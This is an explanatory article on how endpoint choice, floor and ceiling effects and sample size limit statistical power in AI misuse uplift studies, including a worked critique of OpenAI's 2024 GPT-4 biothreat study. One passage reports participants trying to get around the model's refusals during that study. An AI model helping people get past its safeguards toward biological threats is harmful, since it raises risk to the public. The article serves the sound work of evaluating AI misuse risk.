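# How outcome scales, floor effects and ceiling effects limit statistical power in AI misuse uplift studies

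## What uplift studies measure and what statistical power means

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on a task. This improvement, called uplift, is relative to what people can do with the resources they already have, usually the open internet. In research on AI misuse, the tasks stand in for steps toward serious harm, such as drafting a plan or doing laboratory work that a weapon maker would also have to master. Most such studies are randomised controlled trials, the design medical researchers use to test drugs. They have few participants, so whether researchers can detect a real effect often depends on how they score success.

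Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of methodological standards, the RAND Corporation uses it for any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks that bad actors might attempt, and OpenAI has used it for one model version's improvement over another. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, add that the name presumes a benefit from AI access, which some trials do not find.

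Developers need these studies because of promises they have made. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all published safety frameworks that tie the release of a model to risk thresholds, as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues describe in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Some of these promises involve comparisons. OpenAI has promised to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and Anthropic has promised to track whether its models "significantly help" people deploy CBRN weapons. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) collects these pledges and criticizes the companies for each testing them in its own way.

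Quizzing the model alone cannot settle such a comparison. A model may answer expert virology questions, but a novice who relies on it may still ruin the experiment, or might have found the same answers with a search engine. Paskov and colleagues report that policymakers increasingly draw on uplift studies. Seven of the 16 studies discussed in their interviews with practitioners dealt in some way with worst-case misuse.

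### How a study runs

Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they look for people with skills similar to those of the attacker they have in mind. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, advertised around Boston for adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. For Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues set a minimum and a maximum of coursework, invited over 7,000 people and ended with 527 usable participants. Samples are often small because screening, supervision and expert grading cost money. For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI also limited the number of participants on purpose, because each one would be another person who had studied how to make a biological threat.

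Researchers then randomly assign participants to a control arm, which has only the internet, or an AI arm, which has the internet and the model. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average in skill, motivation and other traits, including unmeasured ones. If the arms later perform differently, the cause is either the model or chance. Keeping the control arm from using AI takes some effort because chatbots are easy to get. Control participants who use one anyway raise their arm's results and make the uplift look smaller.

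Both arms receive the same task. Some tasks end in a written plan, as in the simulated attack planning that Mouton, Lucas and Guest organised at RAND (*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, 2024). Others are done at a laboratory bench with harmless material, as in the Los Alamos National Laboratory pilot described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025).

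Participants know whether they have a chatbot, but the people who score their work don't have to. Hong and colleagues had couriers hand over samples from both arms mixed together, under code names. Researchers then compare the arms on an endpoint, the outcome that counts as the result. They choose one primary endpoint in advance, because anyone who picks among several measures after seeing the data will eventually find a difference due to chance.

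### One task, three endpoints

Suppose that participants have 40 days to keep a culture of harmless human cells alive through several rounds of growth, and that the work divides into six steps. Four invented participants might end up like this:

| Participant | Passed or failed | Steps reached (of 6) | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passed | 6 | 15 |
| B | Passed | 6 | 34 |
| C | Failed | 5 | More than 40 |
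| D | Failed | 1 | More than 40 |

The first column of results is a binary endpoint, recorded as yes or no. The second is an ordinal scale, which ranks people, but the distance from step 1 to step 2 may not equal the distance from step 4 to step 5. Rubric scores, which graders give to written plans, are usually ordinal too. The third is time to completion. The times for C and D are censored, meaning that their true values are unknown because C and D had not finished when the study ended.

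These four people differ in how well they worked. A participant's underlying performance is the quality of their work, which varies continuously and which nobody observes directly. Every endpoint captures only part of it. A pass/fail endpoint groups A with B and C with D, although C nearly succeeded and D hardly began. Counting steps separates C from D but not A from B, while counting days separates A from B but not C from D.

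### Ways to express an effect

Suppose 20 of 100 people in the control arm succeed and 40 of 100 in the AI arm. The risk difference is the gap between the two success rates, here 20 percentage points. (Statisticians use "risk" for the probability of any outcome, including a success.) The risk ratio is the AI arm's rate divided by the control arm's, here 2. The odds ratio is the AI arm's odds divided by the control arm's, where odds are the number of successes per failure. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, in the control arm and 40 to 60, or 0.67, in the AI arm, which gives an odds ratio of 2.67.

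For scores, the usual measure is the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the two arms' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within an arm). If the averages are 5 and 6 on a ten-point rubric, the standardised mean difference is 0.5 when the standard deviation is 2, but only 0.25 when it is 4.

As their main metric of harmful uplift, Vaccaro and colleagues propose performance with AI divided by performance without it. For success rates, this is the risk ratio. It is easy to understand, but it becomes infinite when nobody in the control arm succeeds, a case they treat as a flag for a new capability. It also has an upper limit, which falls as the control arm's success rate rises. They give a ratio of 5 as an example of an effect large enough to worry about, but a model that raised success from 25% to 100% would reach only 4. The odds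 ratio has no such limit, whatever the control arm's success rate.

### Significance, power and the minimum detectable effect

Two arms can differ by luck alone. Suppose each arm has ten people, and two succeed in the control arm and five in the AI arm. If the model had no effect, the same seven people would have succeeded in either arm, and random assignment would put five or more of them in the AI arm about 17% of the time. This figure is the p-value for a one-sided test, which looks only for differences in favour of the AI arm. Researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value falls below a threshold set beforehand, usually 5%. With 40 people per arm and the same success rates of 20% and 50%, the p-value drops below 1%.

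Power is the probability that a study yields a significant result when an effect of a stated size exists. When planning their trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the main sequence of tasks. About 75 people per arm would then give 90% power. If the model had raised the success rate only to 30%, power would have been about 48%, and the trial would have been more likely than not to miss a real effect. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size detects with its chosen power. With 75 people per arm, 90% power and a control arm at 18.8%, it is a risk difference of about 21.6 percentage points.

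Like that plan, the worked examples below all use a one-sided test at the 5% level, 90% power and equally sized arms. Unless another value is given, they also use the plan's odds ratio of 2.93, which corresponds to success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%.

Both percentages are open to dispute. OpenAI observes that standard methods guard mainly against false alarms, whereas in risk evaluation a missed effect may do far more harm. For the same reason, Vaccaro and colleagues ask for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of safety concern. In a one-sided test, that takes about a quarter more participants than 90% power does. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead guards more strictly against false alarms, with a significance threshold of 0.5% for novel causal claims. If a trial with 90% power at the 5% threshold adopted that threshold without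 adding participants, its power would fall to about 64%. That seems a poor tradeoff for a study meant to give warning.

Romero-Severson and colleagues would replace formal hypothesis testing in uplift studies with detailed observations at each step, because people vary too much and outcomes are too hard to measure. Such records can show where a model helps. But anyone who claims that the model caused a difference between arms still has to rule out chance, which can produce a large difference when each arm has five people.

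### How the endpoint enters the calculation

Three quantities determine power: the size of the effect, the spread of scores and the number of participants. For average scores the arithmetic is short. The standard error is the typical amount by which luck moves the observed difference between the arms. To be significant at 5%, the observed difference must exceed 1.645 standard errors. For nine trials in ten to clear that bar, the true difference must lie a further 1.282 standard errors above it. It follows that

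participants per arm ≈ 17.1 ÷ (standardised mean difference)²

where 17.1 is twice the square of 1.645 + 1.282. An effect of 0.5 needs about 69 people per arm. Halve the effect, or double the spread, and the study needs four times as many.

The choice of endpoint doesn't change the number of participants, but it does change the other two quantities. If the model raises everyone's underlying performance by the same amount, and that performance follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve close to the normal one, then the odds ratio for passing is the same wherever the researchers put the pass mark. This makes the odds ratio a good constant for comparing endpoints. The risk difference, however, changes with the pass mark. With an odds ratio of 2.93, success rates rise from 50% to about 75% if half the control arm reaches the pass mark, but from 5% to about 13% if only 5% of the control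 arm reaches it. The model helps people equally in both cases, but the risk difference is about 25 percentage points in the first and about 8 in the second.

On the underlying scale, the same improvement is a standardised mean difference of about 0.59. If researchers could measure underlying performance without error, they would need about 49 people per arm, according to the formula. With a pass/fail endpoint and 18.8% of the control arm passing, they need 75.

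### Sample sizes in published studies

| Study | Sample | How the sample divides |
|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 participants | 5 per arm |
| Mouton and colleagues | 15 teams | Several types of team, with or without a model |
| OpenAI | 100 participants | 25 per arm among experts, 25 per arm among students |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 participants | 76 in the control arm, 77 in the AI arm |
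| Gupta and colleagues | 527 participants | Four weapon domains with three groups each, 35 to 49 people per group |

Uplift studies on other subjects are sometimes much larger. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

Total sample sizes make some of these designs look more powerful than they are, because power depends on the size of the groups that the researchers compare. With 25 people per arm, the minimum detectable effect is a standardised mean difference of about 0.83, large enough to put the average member of the AI arm above roughly 80% of the control arm. With 75 per arm, it is 0.48. With five per arm, it is about 2, so the average member of the AI arm would have to outperform nearly everyone in the control arm. All three figures assume a score that varies smoothly with performance,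 and a coarser endpoint would make them larger.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

In the example with ten people per arm, success rates of 20% and 50% did not differ significantly. A rough 90% confidence interval for the difference, meaning the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from −3 to +63 percentage points. The data are therefore consistent both with the model having no effect and with it tripling the success rate.

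Both readers and authors confuse the two statements. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes the RAND team's conclusion that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, and thinks it may overstate the results because the study covered only planning. The small sample of 15 teams is another reason for caution.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests to support a claim of safety. In these tests, researchers name in advance the smallest uplift that would matter, then check whether the data exclude it. This requires a large sample. Suppose 20% of people succeed without the model and the model adds nothing. To have a 90% chance of ruling out an uplift of 10 percentage points, a study would need about 274 people per arm, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

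## Binary task success as an endpoint

A binary endpoint is usually the closest of the three kinds to what matters for harm, because a weapon project that fails at its last step injures nobody, however good the earlier steps were. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring the capability of interest rather than a proxy that is easy to score, and warns that AI can raise scores by making answers more fluent or longer. A chatbot can make a poor plan read well, but that doesn't affect whether the cells in a dish survive.

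Binary task success also makes blinding easier. A grader who reads a written plan may guess from its style whether a chatbot helped write it. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, instruments measured most of the samples and staff compared the readings with a fixed criterion. The result is also easy to explain. Most readers understand that 20 people in 100 succeeded without the model and 40 in 100 with it, but few could say what a gain of 0.6 points on a rubric means.

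Rombach, Knight and Peckham (2020), in *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data*, warn that binary results can depend heavily on what researchers assume about missing participants. A common choice is to count everyone who drops out as a failure, which suits a misuse study because an attacker who gives up has also failed. But this brings the two success rates closer. If one person in six leaves each arm, rates of 18.8% and 40.4% fall to 15.7% and 33.7%, and the number of participants needed rises by about 30%.

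### The sample-size formula

For two success rates, the calculation resembles the one for average scores. Let p₀ be the success rate in the control arm and p₁ the rate in the AI arm. Then

participants per arm ≈ 8.56 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

where 8.56 is the square of 1.645 + 1.282, the same two numbers as before. The terms in square brackets are the variances of a yes/no outcome in each arm. A variance of this kind is largest when half the people succeed and shrinks towards zero when nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone succeeds.

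For success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, the variances are 0.153 and 0.241, and the squared difference is 0.0467. The formula gives about 72 people per arm. Hong and colleagues planned for 75 because the standard z-test, which divides the observed difference by its standard error, estimates the variance from both arms pooled. This makes the variance estimate slightly larger when the rates differ. The examples below use the simpler formula.

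As with average scores, the size of the difference affects the required sample size most. If the model raised success only half as much, to 29.6%, the study would need about 265 people per arm.

### What a pass mark discards

Many binary outcomes start out as finer measurements. In the cell-culture task of Hong and colleagues' trial, a machine measured the percentage of living cells in each sample, and the last two samples had to reach 85%. A participant at 84% therefore counted the same as one whose cells had all died. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, object to this in medical research as well: a cut makes people just on either side of it look very different when they are very similar. (To dichotomise is to turn a measurement into two categories.)

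The loss of power follows from how few people a cut can register. Suppose underlying performance follows a normal distribution and the model improves everyone by a tenth of a standard deviation. Only people just below the pass mark go from failing to passing. If the mark is at the median, they are about 4 people in 100. If only 10% of the control arm reaches the mark, they are fewer than 2 in 100, and if only 5% reaches it, about 1 in 100. The chance variation in the success rate also falls as the mark moves away from the median, but not as fast. For a small improvement the result is

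share of information kept = φ(c)² ÷ [p(1 − p)]

where p is the share of the control arm that passes and φ(c) is the height of the standard normal curve at the pass mark. If an endpoint keeps 64% of the information, then 100 participants give as much power as 64 would with the original measurement.

| Share of control arm that passes | Information kept | Participants needed, compared with the uncut measurement |
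|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 49% | 2.0 times |
| 10% | 34% | 2.9 times |
| 5% | 22% | 4.5 times |
| 1% | 7% | 14 times |

The value for a pass mark at the median is exactly 2/π. Because the normal curve is symmetric, a pass mark that 90% of people reach loses as much information as one that 10% reach.

These figures are for small improvements. The loss is smaller in the planning example, which needs 72 people per arm instead of the 49 that perfect measurement would require, so the pass/fail cut wastes about a third of the sample. The loss is smaller partly because the example assumes a logistic curve, not a normal one, and partly because a large improvement moves the AI arm from the tail towards the middle of the scale, where a cut discards less information.

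Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated the same losses for correlations between two measurements when one is split into two categories. With a true correlation of 0.30 and 80 people, a split at the mean lowered power from 78% to 57%, which 50 people would have given without the split. Reaching 80% power took 133 people instead of 84, an increase of 58%. A split one standard deviation from the mean was equivalent to discarding 55% of the cases. Cohen also rejected the common argument that a crude measurement doesn't justify a fine scale, because splitting adds further error to the error already in the measurement. He conceded that the losses may be somewhat smaller in real data, which never follow a normal distribution exactly.

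Medical researchers seem to know that binary outcomes lose information, but to underestimate how much. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information involved in dichotomisation* (Erik, 2026) summarises a study by Erik and the statisticians Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell of 21,435 randomised trials. The 66% of trials with a binary outcome had more participants on average, but also larger standard errors and fewer significant results. Erik, Senn and Harrell conclude that researchers enlarge their samples to make up for the lost information, but not by enough. The comparison is indirect, since some outcomes, such as death, are binary to begin with. Still, uplift researchers who can recruit only a few dozen people per arm are even less able to compensate.

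Researchers can also abuse the choice of pass mark. Altman and Royston warn against trying several cutoffs and keeping the one with the smallest p-value, because this exaggerates the effect and often produces a false positive. Hong and colleagues lowered the mark for one task to a fifth of its original value after the study had ended, because the materials they had supplied made the original mark unrealistic. They did this before they knew which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour one arm.

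### When a cut is justified

Some thresholds mark a real change in the outcome. If a procedure works only above a certain level of purity, small differences below that level don't matter in practice, and an average over all participants mixes them with differences that do. Cohen allowed that splitting a variable at a threshold can strengthen a correlation when the relation between two variables is a sudden step, but he thought such cases were rare in the social sciences and preferred even then to model the step with the full data. Most pass marks in uplift studies are chosen by people rather than set by a natural step, as when OpenAI treated 8 out of 10 as the threshold for concern.

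A pass mark can also reveal an effect that averages hide. In the discussion below Erik's post, a reader named Mathias pointed out that a treatment may change the spread of results without changing the mean. This could easily happen with a chatbot that helps some users a great deal and misleads others. Suppose the average stays the same but the standard deviation doubles. About 16% of the control arm and 31% of the AI arm would then reach a mark set one control-arm standard deviation above the average. A comparison of averages would miss this near doubling in the number of people capable of the task, which is the effect that matters in a misuse study.

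Uneven agreement among graders is another argument for a binary endpoint. *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation* examines a scale on which psychiatrists rate how well patients respond to lithium. In simulated data where raters agreed at one end of the scale but not the other, splitting the scale near one end preserved more power than using the full scale or splitting it at the median. Agreement on attack plans may be similarly uneven if graders can recognise a complete plan but disagree about how to rank incomplete ones.

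The need for a yes/no decision is a weaker reason to use a binary endpoint. Another reader of Erik's post observed that a track coach must either select a runner or not, but still times the race with a stopwatch. Snapinn and Jiang (2007), in *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, examine trials that divide patients into "responders" and "non-responders" to show that a drug's benefit is large enough to matter. They find that this division loses a lot of statistical efficiency without showing that the benefit is large enough, and they prefer to assess significance and relevance separately. An uplift study could likewise test for an effect on the finer measurement and report the two success rates alongside it.

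A finer measurement can replace a binary endpoint only if gains on it carry over to final success. A model might help novices choose materials and get started but be useless for the last, hardest step. Scores for partial progress would then rise without anyone becoming more dangerous. A binary endpoint does not depend on early gains carrying over, which is the best reason to pay for the extra participants it requires. If the budget allows only a small sample, however, a binary endpoint may have too little power to show whether the model raises final success.

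### Endpoints that require several successes

An attacker must usually get several things right, so researchers sometimes count participants as successful only if they complete every task in a set. Hong and colleagues required three tasks. This endpoint is closer to real harm than success on any single task, but its effect on power depends on how hard the tasks are.

This example has three independent tasks, meaning that success at one does not predict success at another. The model multiplies the odds of success at each task by 1.86, which is smaller than the usual 2.93 because the effects accumulate across tasks.

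| Success rate per task in control arm | Endpoint | Control arm | AI arm | Difference | Participants per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | One task | 50.0% | 65.0% | 15.0 points | 182 |
| 50% | All three tasks | 12.5% | 27.5% | 15.0 points | 118 |
| 30% | One task | 30.0% | 44.3% | 14.3 points | 191 |
| 30% | All three tasks | 2.7% | 8.7% | 6.0 points | 251 |

Requiring success on all three tasks compounds the AI arm's relative advantage. At a 50% base rate (the control arm's success rate), the AI arm succeeds 1.3 times as often as the control arm on one task and 1.3³, or 2.2, times as often on all three. But both success rates fall, and in the upper half of the table the two changes cancel out, leaving the difference at 15 points. The variance drops by about a third because both rates have moved away from 50%, so the study needs fewer people.

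At a 30% base rate, the variance falls much further, to less than a quarter of its former value. But the difference shrinks from 14.3 points to 6.0, so its square falls to less than a fifth. The smaller difference therefore reduces power more than the smaller variance increases it. With this odds ratio, the two effects cancel at a base rate of about 36% per task.

Real tasks are rarely independent, because a careful person tends to do well at all of them. Hong and colleagues expected between 42% and 58.5% of the control arm to pass each task, and between 58% and 85.5% of the AI arm. If the tasks were independent, these rates would imply overall success rates of about 13% and 31%, and the trial would need 85 people per arm. The researchers instead assumed a correlation of 0.40 between two of the tasks, which raised the overall rates to 18.8% and 40.4% and lowered the requirement to 72 people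 per arm. Planners often have little evidence for such an assumption, but here it reduced the required sample by about 15%.

Errors in estimating each task's difficulty also compound. If planners expect 50% of the control arm to pass each of three independent tasks but the true figure is 40%, the expected share passing all three is 6.4%, about half the 12.5% they planned for.

Researchers who have recorded three results per person can also compare the average number of tasks completed. If the tasks are independent, this needs only about 61 people per arm at a base rate of 50% and 64 at a base rate of 30%, because each person contributes three observations. Correlation between tasks increases the number needed, to about 109 per arm at the 50% base rate if every pair has a correlation of 0.4. However, the average does not distinguish three people who each complete one task from one person who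 completes all three, even though only that one person could carry out the whole sequence.

### Exact tests when successes are few

If an endpoint requires several successes from each participant, only a few participants may meet it. The z-test is then unreliable because it assumes that chance differences between the arms follow a smooth bell curve. With so few successes, the possible differences are few and far apart, and their distribution may be lopsided.

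Suppose each arm has 75 people, and three succeed in the AI arm and none in the control arm. The z-test gives a p-value of 4%, which is significant. Fisher's exact test, which gave the 17% in the earlier example with ten people per arm, gives 12%. It counts the possible random assignments directly instead of approximating them with a bell curve. If the model made no difference, all three successes would land in the AI arm in about one in eight of those assignments.

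Hong and colleagues registered a z-test before their trial began. They replaced it with Fisher's test because successes were so rare, and they made the change before they learned who was in which arm.

Fisher's test keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen threshold in a sample of any size, but the rate is usually lower than it needs to be. This is because the p-value can take only certain values, and the largest one below 5% may be far below it. With 75 people per arm, four successes in the AI arm and none in the control arm give a p-value of 6%, so no result with four or fewer successes in total can be significant. Five successes to none give 2.9%. If the true success rate is 5% in both arms, the test produces a false positive only about 2% of the time instead of 5%, and this extra caution reduces power. For the planned rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, a standard approximation puts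 the required sample at about 84 per arm, compared with 75 for the z-test.

The choice of test can matter even when successes are common. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI arm and 55.3% of the control arm succeeded. Fisher's test gave a p-value of 5.9%, whereas a z-test on the same data gives about 4.2%. These p-values represent practically the same strength of evidence, but a reader who looks only at significance at the 5% level would draw opposite conclusions from them.

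Barnard's exact test, which George Barnard proposed in 1945, recovers some of the lost power. Fisher's test treats the total number of successes as fixed, while Barnard's lets it vary between runs of the same study. For each success rate that the two arms might share, Barnard's test calculates the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, and the largest of these probabilities is the p-value. A result of four successes to none narrowly misses significance under Fisher's test, but its p-value under Barnard's test is well below 5%.

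Barnard's test needs more computation, which no longer matters, and a rule for deciding which results count as more extreme. Fisher's test is easier to justify in a randomised study, because a model that helps nobody would leave the total number of successes unchanged however participants were assigned. Both tests control the false positive rate, so researchers who expect few successes can name Barnard's test in their analysis plan and gain power without recruiting more participants.

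## Rubric scores on ordinal scales

A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached, which graders use to score a written plan or a course of work. Unlike a pass/fail endpoint, it gives partial credit for unsuccessful work, which helps most when few people succeed.

For its 2024 study of GPT-4, OpenAI had the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific write a rubric for each task, starting from an ideal answer. Graders scored each response from 1 to 10 on accuracy, completeness and innovation. Accuracy measured whether the response contained all the key steps, completeness measured whether it contained the practical details needed to carry them out, and innovation measured whether it took a new approach. One expert graded each response without knowing whether the participant had used the model, a second expert confirmed the scores, and an AI grader checked them again.

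Gupta and colleagues divided each plan into elements, such as acquisition and production, and had experts rate the accuracy and completeness of each element on an 11-point scale. The rubric can be simpler for laboratory work. In the invented cell-culture example, the score was the number of steps a participant reached.

### Why the steps of a scale need not be equal

A rubric score is a count of items that differ in difficulty. One point may require a fact that anyone can look up in a minute, while another may require a judgement that takes years of practice. A participant who moves from 2 to 4 and one who moves from 8 to 10 both gain two points, but the second may have gone from a flawed plan to a workable one.

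Unequal steps can distort any statistic that treats points as equal units. In their review of earlier studies, Vaccaro and colleagues summarise OpenAI's result as an uplift ratio of 1.15, meaning the AI arm scored 15% higher than the control arm. They argue that such ratios allow comparisons between studies even when the underlying measure is a subjective quality score. But a ratio makes sense only if zero points means zero performance, and a scale from 1 to 10 has no zero. Averages of 5 and 5.75 give a ratio of 1.15. If the researchers had numbered the same ten levels from 0 to 9, the same work would have averaged 4 and 4.75, giving a ratio of 1.19.

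### Three ways to compare the arms

Suppose graders use five levels, where 5 is a complete plan, and the model multiplies the odds of reaching any given level by 2.93. The arms might then look like this:

| Level | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.2% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 24.4% | 15.6% |
| 3 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 15.6% | 24.4% |
| 5 | 11.8% | 28.2% |

The simplest analysis compares average scores, usually with a t-test, which divides the difference by its standard error. Here the averages are 2.58 and 3.42, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. By the formula for average scores, the study needs about 45 people per arm. The calculation assumes that all steps between levels are equal, so numbering the levels differently can change or even reverse the result.

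The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test is a rank test, which uses only the order of the scores. Researchers rank all participants from lowest to highest score, regardless of arm, and participants with equal scores share the average of their ranks. If the AI arm's ranks add up to more than random assignment would plausibly produce, the difference is significant. The corresponding effect size is the probability that a random member of the AI arm outscores a random member of the control arm, with ties counting as half. It is 67% in this example and would be 50% if the model had no effect.

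Renumbering the levels does not change the result of a rank test, but the test does not measure how much better the higher-scoring plans are. Researchers often describe it as a comparison of medians, which is correct only if the two distributions have the same shape.

The proportional-odds model estimates one odds ratio for the whole scale. A five-level scale can be split into "below" and "at or above" at four points, and the model assumes the odds ratio is the same at all four. The University of Virginia Library's *Power and Sample Size Calculations for Ordered Categorical Data* illustrates this with an example by the statistician John Whitehead, in which doctors rate patients as very good, good, moderate or poor. In the control group, 70% are rated good or better, and the treatment should raise this to 85%, an odds ratio of 2.43. Applying the same ratio at the other splits raises the share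 rated very good from 20% to 38% and the share rated moderate or better from 90% to 96%.

With two arms and no other variables, the rank test is a significance test within this model, so the two nearly always agree. The model also estimates the size of the effect, and researchers can add information such as a participant's prior coursework. Its weakness is that it assumes a constant odds ratio. White, Marley-Zagar and colleagues (2023) note in *artcat*, a guide to sample-size software for ordered outcomes, that when the assumption fails, the estimate becomes an average over the cuts. This average can hide a large effect at one of them.

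All three analyses can miss an increase in the number of people who produce a complete plan. Suppose everyone in the control arm scores 4, while the model lowers half of the AI arm to 2 and raises the other half to 5. Half the AI arm has then produced a complete plan, and nobody in the control arm has. But the AI arm's average is only 3.5, so a comparison of means suggests that the model makes people less capable. If the researchers had numbered the top level 10 instead of 5, the AI arm's average would be 6 and the conclusion would reverse. The rank test finds no difference, because members of the AI arm outscore members of the control arm exactly half the time. The proportional-odds model can't summarize the result in one sensible odds ratio, because the ratio is infinite for reaching level 5 and zero for reaching level 3. Real data are rarely this extreme, but the example is a good reason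 to publish the share of each arm at every level, whichever test the researchers choose.

### Whitehead's sample-size formula

In 1993 Whitehead published a formula for the number of participants that a proportional-odds analysis needs. For equal arms it is

participants per arm ≈ 6(zα + zβ)² ÷ [θ²(1 − Σp̄³)]

where zα and zβ are the familiar 1.645 and 1.282, and θ is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. For each level of the scale, p̄ is the share of participants at that level, averaged over the two arms. The symbol Σ means that the cubes of these shares are added up.

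An odds ratio of 2.93 has a logarithm of 1.075, so the formula without its final bracketed term comes to about 44.5. In the five-level example, each level holds 20% of participants on average. The cube of 0.2 is 0.008, and five of these add up to 0.04, so the bracketed term is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. The study therefore needs 44.5 ÷ 0.96, or about 46 people per arm.

That last term is the share of an infinitely fine scale's information that this scale keeps. It is largest when participants are spread evenly over the levels and shrinks when most of them fall into one. In Whitehead's example with the doctors' ratings, nearly half the patients are rated "good" and the scale keeps 86% of the information.

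The formula also covers binary outcomes, which are scales with two levels. If p̄ is the average success rate, the last term becomes 1 − p̄³ − (1 − p̄)³, which simplifies to 3p̄(1 − p̄). For success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, p̄ is 0.296 and the term is 0.625, so the study needs about 71 people per arm, close to the 72 given by the formula for two success rates. Moving from pass/fail to five well-filled levels reduces the number of participants needed by about a third.

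The figure of 46 people per arm is also below the 49 that a study would need if it measured underlying performance perfectly and compared averages. A logistic distribution has more extreme values than a normal one, and these add noise to an average but have little effect on ranks. A rank-based analysis of perfect measurements would need about 44 or 45 people per arm.

Whitehead's formula slightly overestimates power when effects are large. In simulations by White and colleagues of a six-level influenza outcome, samples meant to give 90% power gave 88.4% when the treatment divided the odds of a bad outcome by five, and 89.2% when it divided them by about 3.3. At an odds ratio of 2.93, the error should be under one percentage point. For two-level outcomes, Harrell's *popower function*, the documentation for another sample-size program, cites a 1996 letter by Julious and Campbell showing that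 the formula is accurate. The formula is less accurate when the outcome is rare and the effect very large. When 2% of the control group has a bad outcome and the treatment divides the odds by five, White and colleagues calculate a total sample of 1,365 participants with Whitehead's formula and 1,968 with the standard method for binary data.

Adding levels to a scale increases power only if they divide a category that holds many participants. White and colleagues start with a binary outcome that needs 216 participants in total. Splitting off a category that holds 1% of the control group leaves the number at 216, whereas splitting the largest category, with 60% of the control group, into two equal parts reduces it to 154. A study where most plans are poor would therefore gain more power if graders distinguished among poor plans than if they refined the top of the scale, though those distinctions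 may not matter for safety.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI published its study in January 2024. The participants were 50 experts with biology doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students used the standard version, and some spent considerable time trying to get around its refusals.

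Each participant worked on five tasks, one for each stage OpenAI identifies in creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each task was about a different biological agent, so that nobody would learn a complete process. Sessions lasted up to five hours, and all but two participants finished.

| Average gain with GPT-4, in points on a 10-point scale | Experts | Students |
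|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

OpenAI described these gains as mild, and none was statistically significant in either one-sided t-tests or Mann–Whitney tests. Participants with access to the model did not finish faster or find the tasks easier. Each task took 20 to 30 minutes on average. Innovation scores were low in both arms, perhaps because participants relied on well-known methods and didn't need new ones.

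The study's minimum detectable effect was about 0.83 standard deviations. The experts' gain of 0.88 points would have reached it only if the standard deviation had been about 1.1 points or less, which is narrow for a ten-point scale. The students' gain of 0.25 points would have required a standard deviation of 0.3 points or less.

OpenAI also applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 50 comparisons (five measures × five tasks × two groups), the threshold fell from 5% to 0.1%, and the minimum detectable effect rose from 0.83 to 1.24 standard deviations. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison tested.

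This footnote became the centre of a dispute. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argues that the correction is meant for researchers who try many unrelated comparisons without a hypothesis. He says OpenAI had one obvious hypothesis, that the model makes people more accurate, and should have checked it with a single test. Walsh reports that critics objected mainly to the correction. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend publishing both corrected and uncorrected p-values, because a strict correction can hide a real risk.

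Marcus is right that a single test of total accuracy would have suited the question better, but OpenAI would have had to choose that test in advance. He calls for a larger study of experts with one preregistered test, and the footnote allows a rough estimate of how large. If the footnote refers to the experts, whose gain was larger, their total accuracy must have risen by at least 0.47 standard deviations to be significant with 25 people per arm. A new study would need about 76 people per arm to detect an effect of that size with 90% power.

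To assess whether the gains mattered in practice, OpenAI then counted how many participants scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy on each task and compared the arms with Barnard's exact test. More people reached 8 with the model on almost every task, but no difference was statistically significant. Results for a threshold of 7 were similar. Thresholds of 9 and 10 were uninformative because very few people scored that high on any task except ideation. When OpenAI counted the tasks on which each expert met the threshold, it found effects it called "moderately large", but they were still not significant.

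Marcus points to the formulation task, in which one of 25 experts without the model and four of 25 with it reached the threshold. This fourfold increase is weak evidence, since Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.17 and an uncorrected z-test gives about 0.08. When 4% of the control arm reaches a threshold, a study with 25 people per arm has 90% power only if about 34% of the AI arm reaches it.

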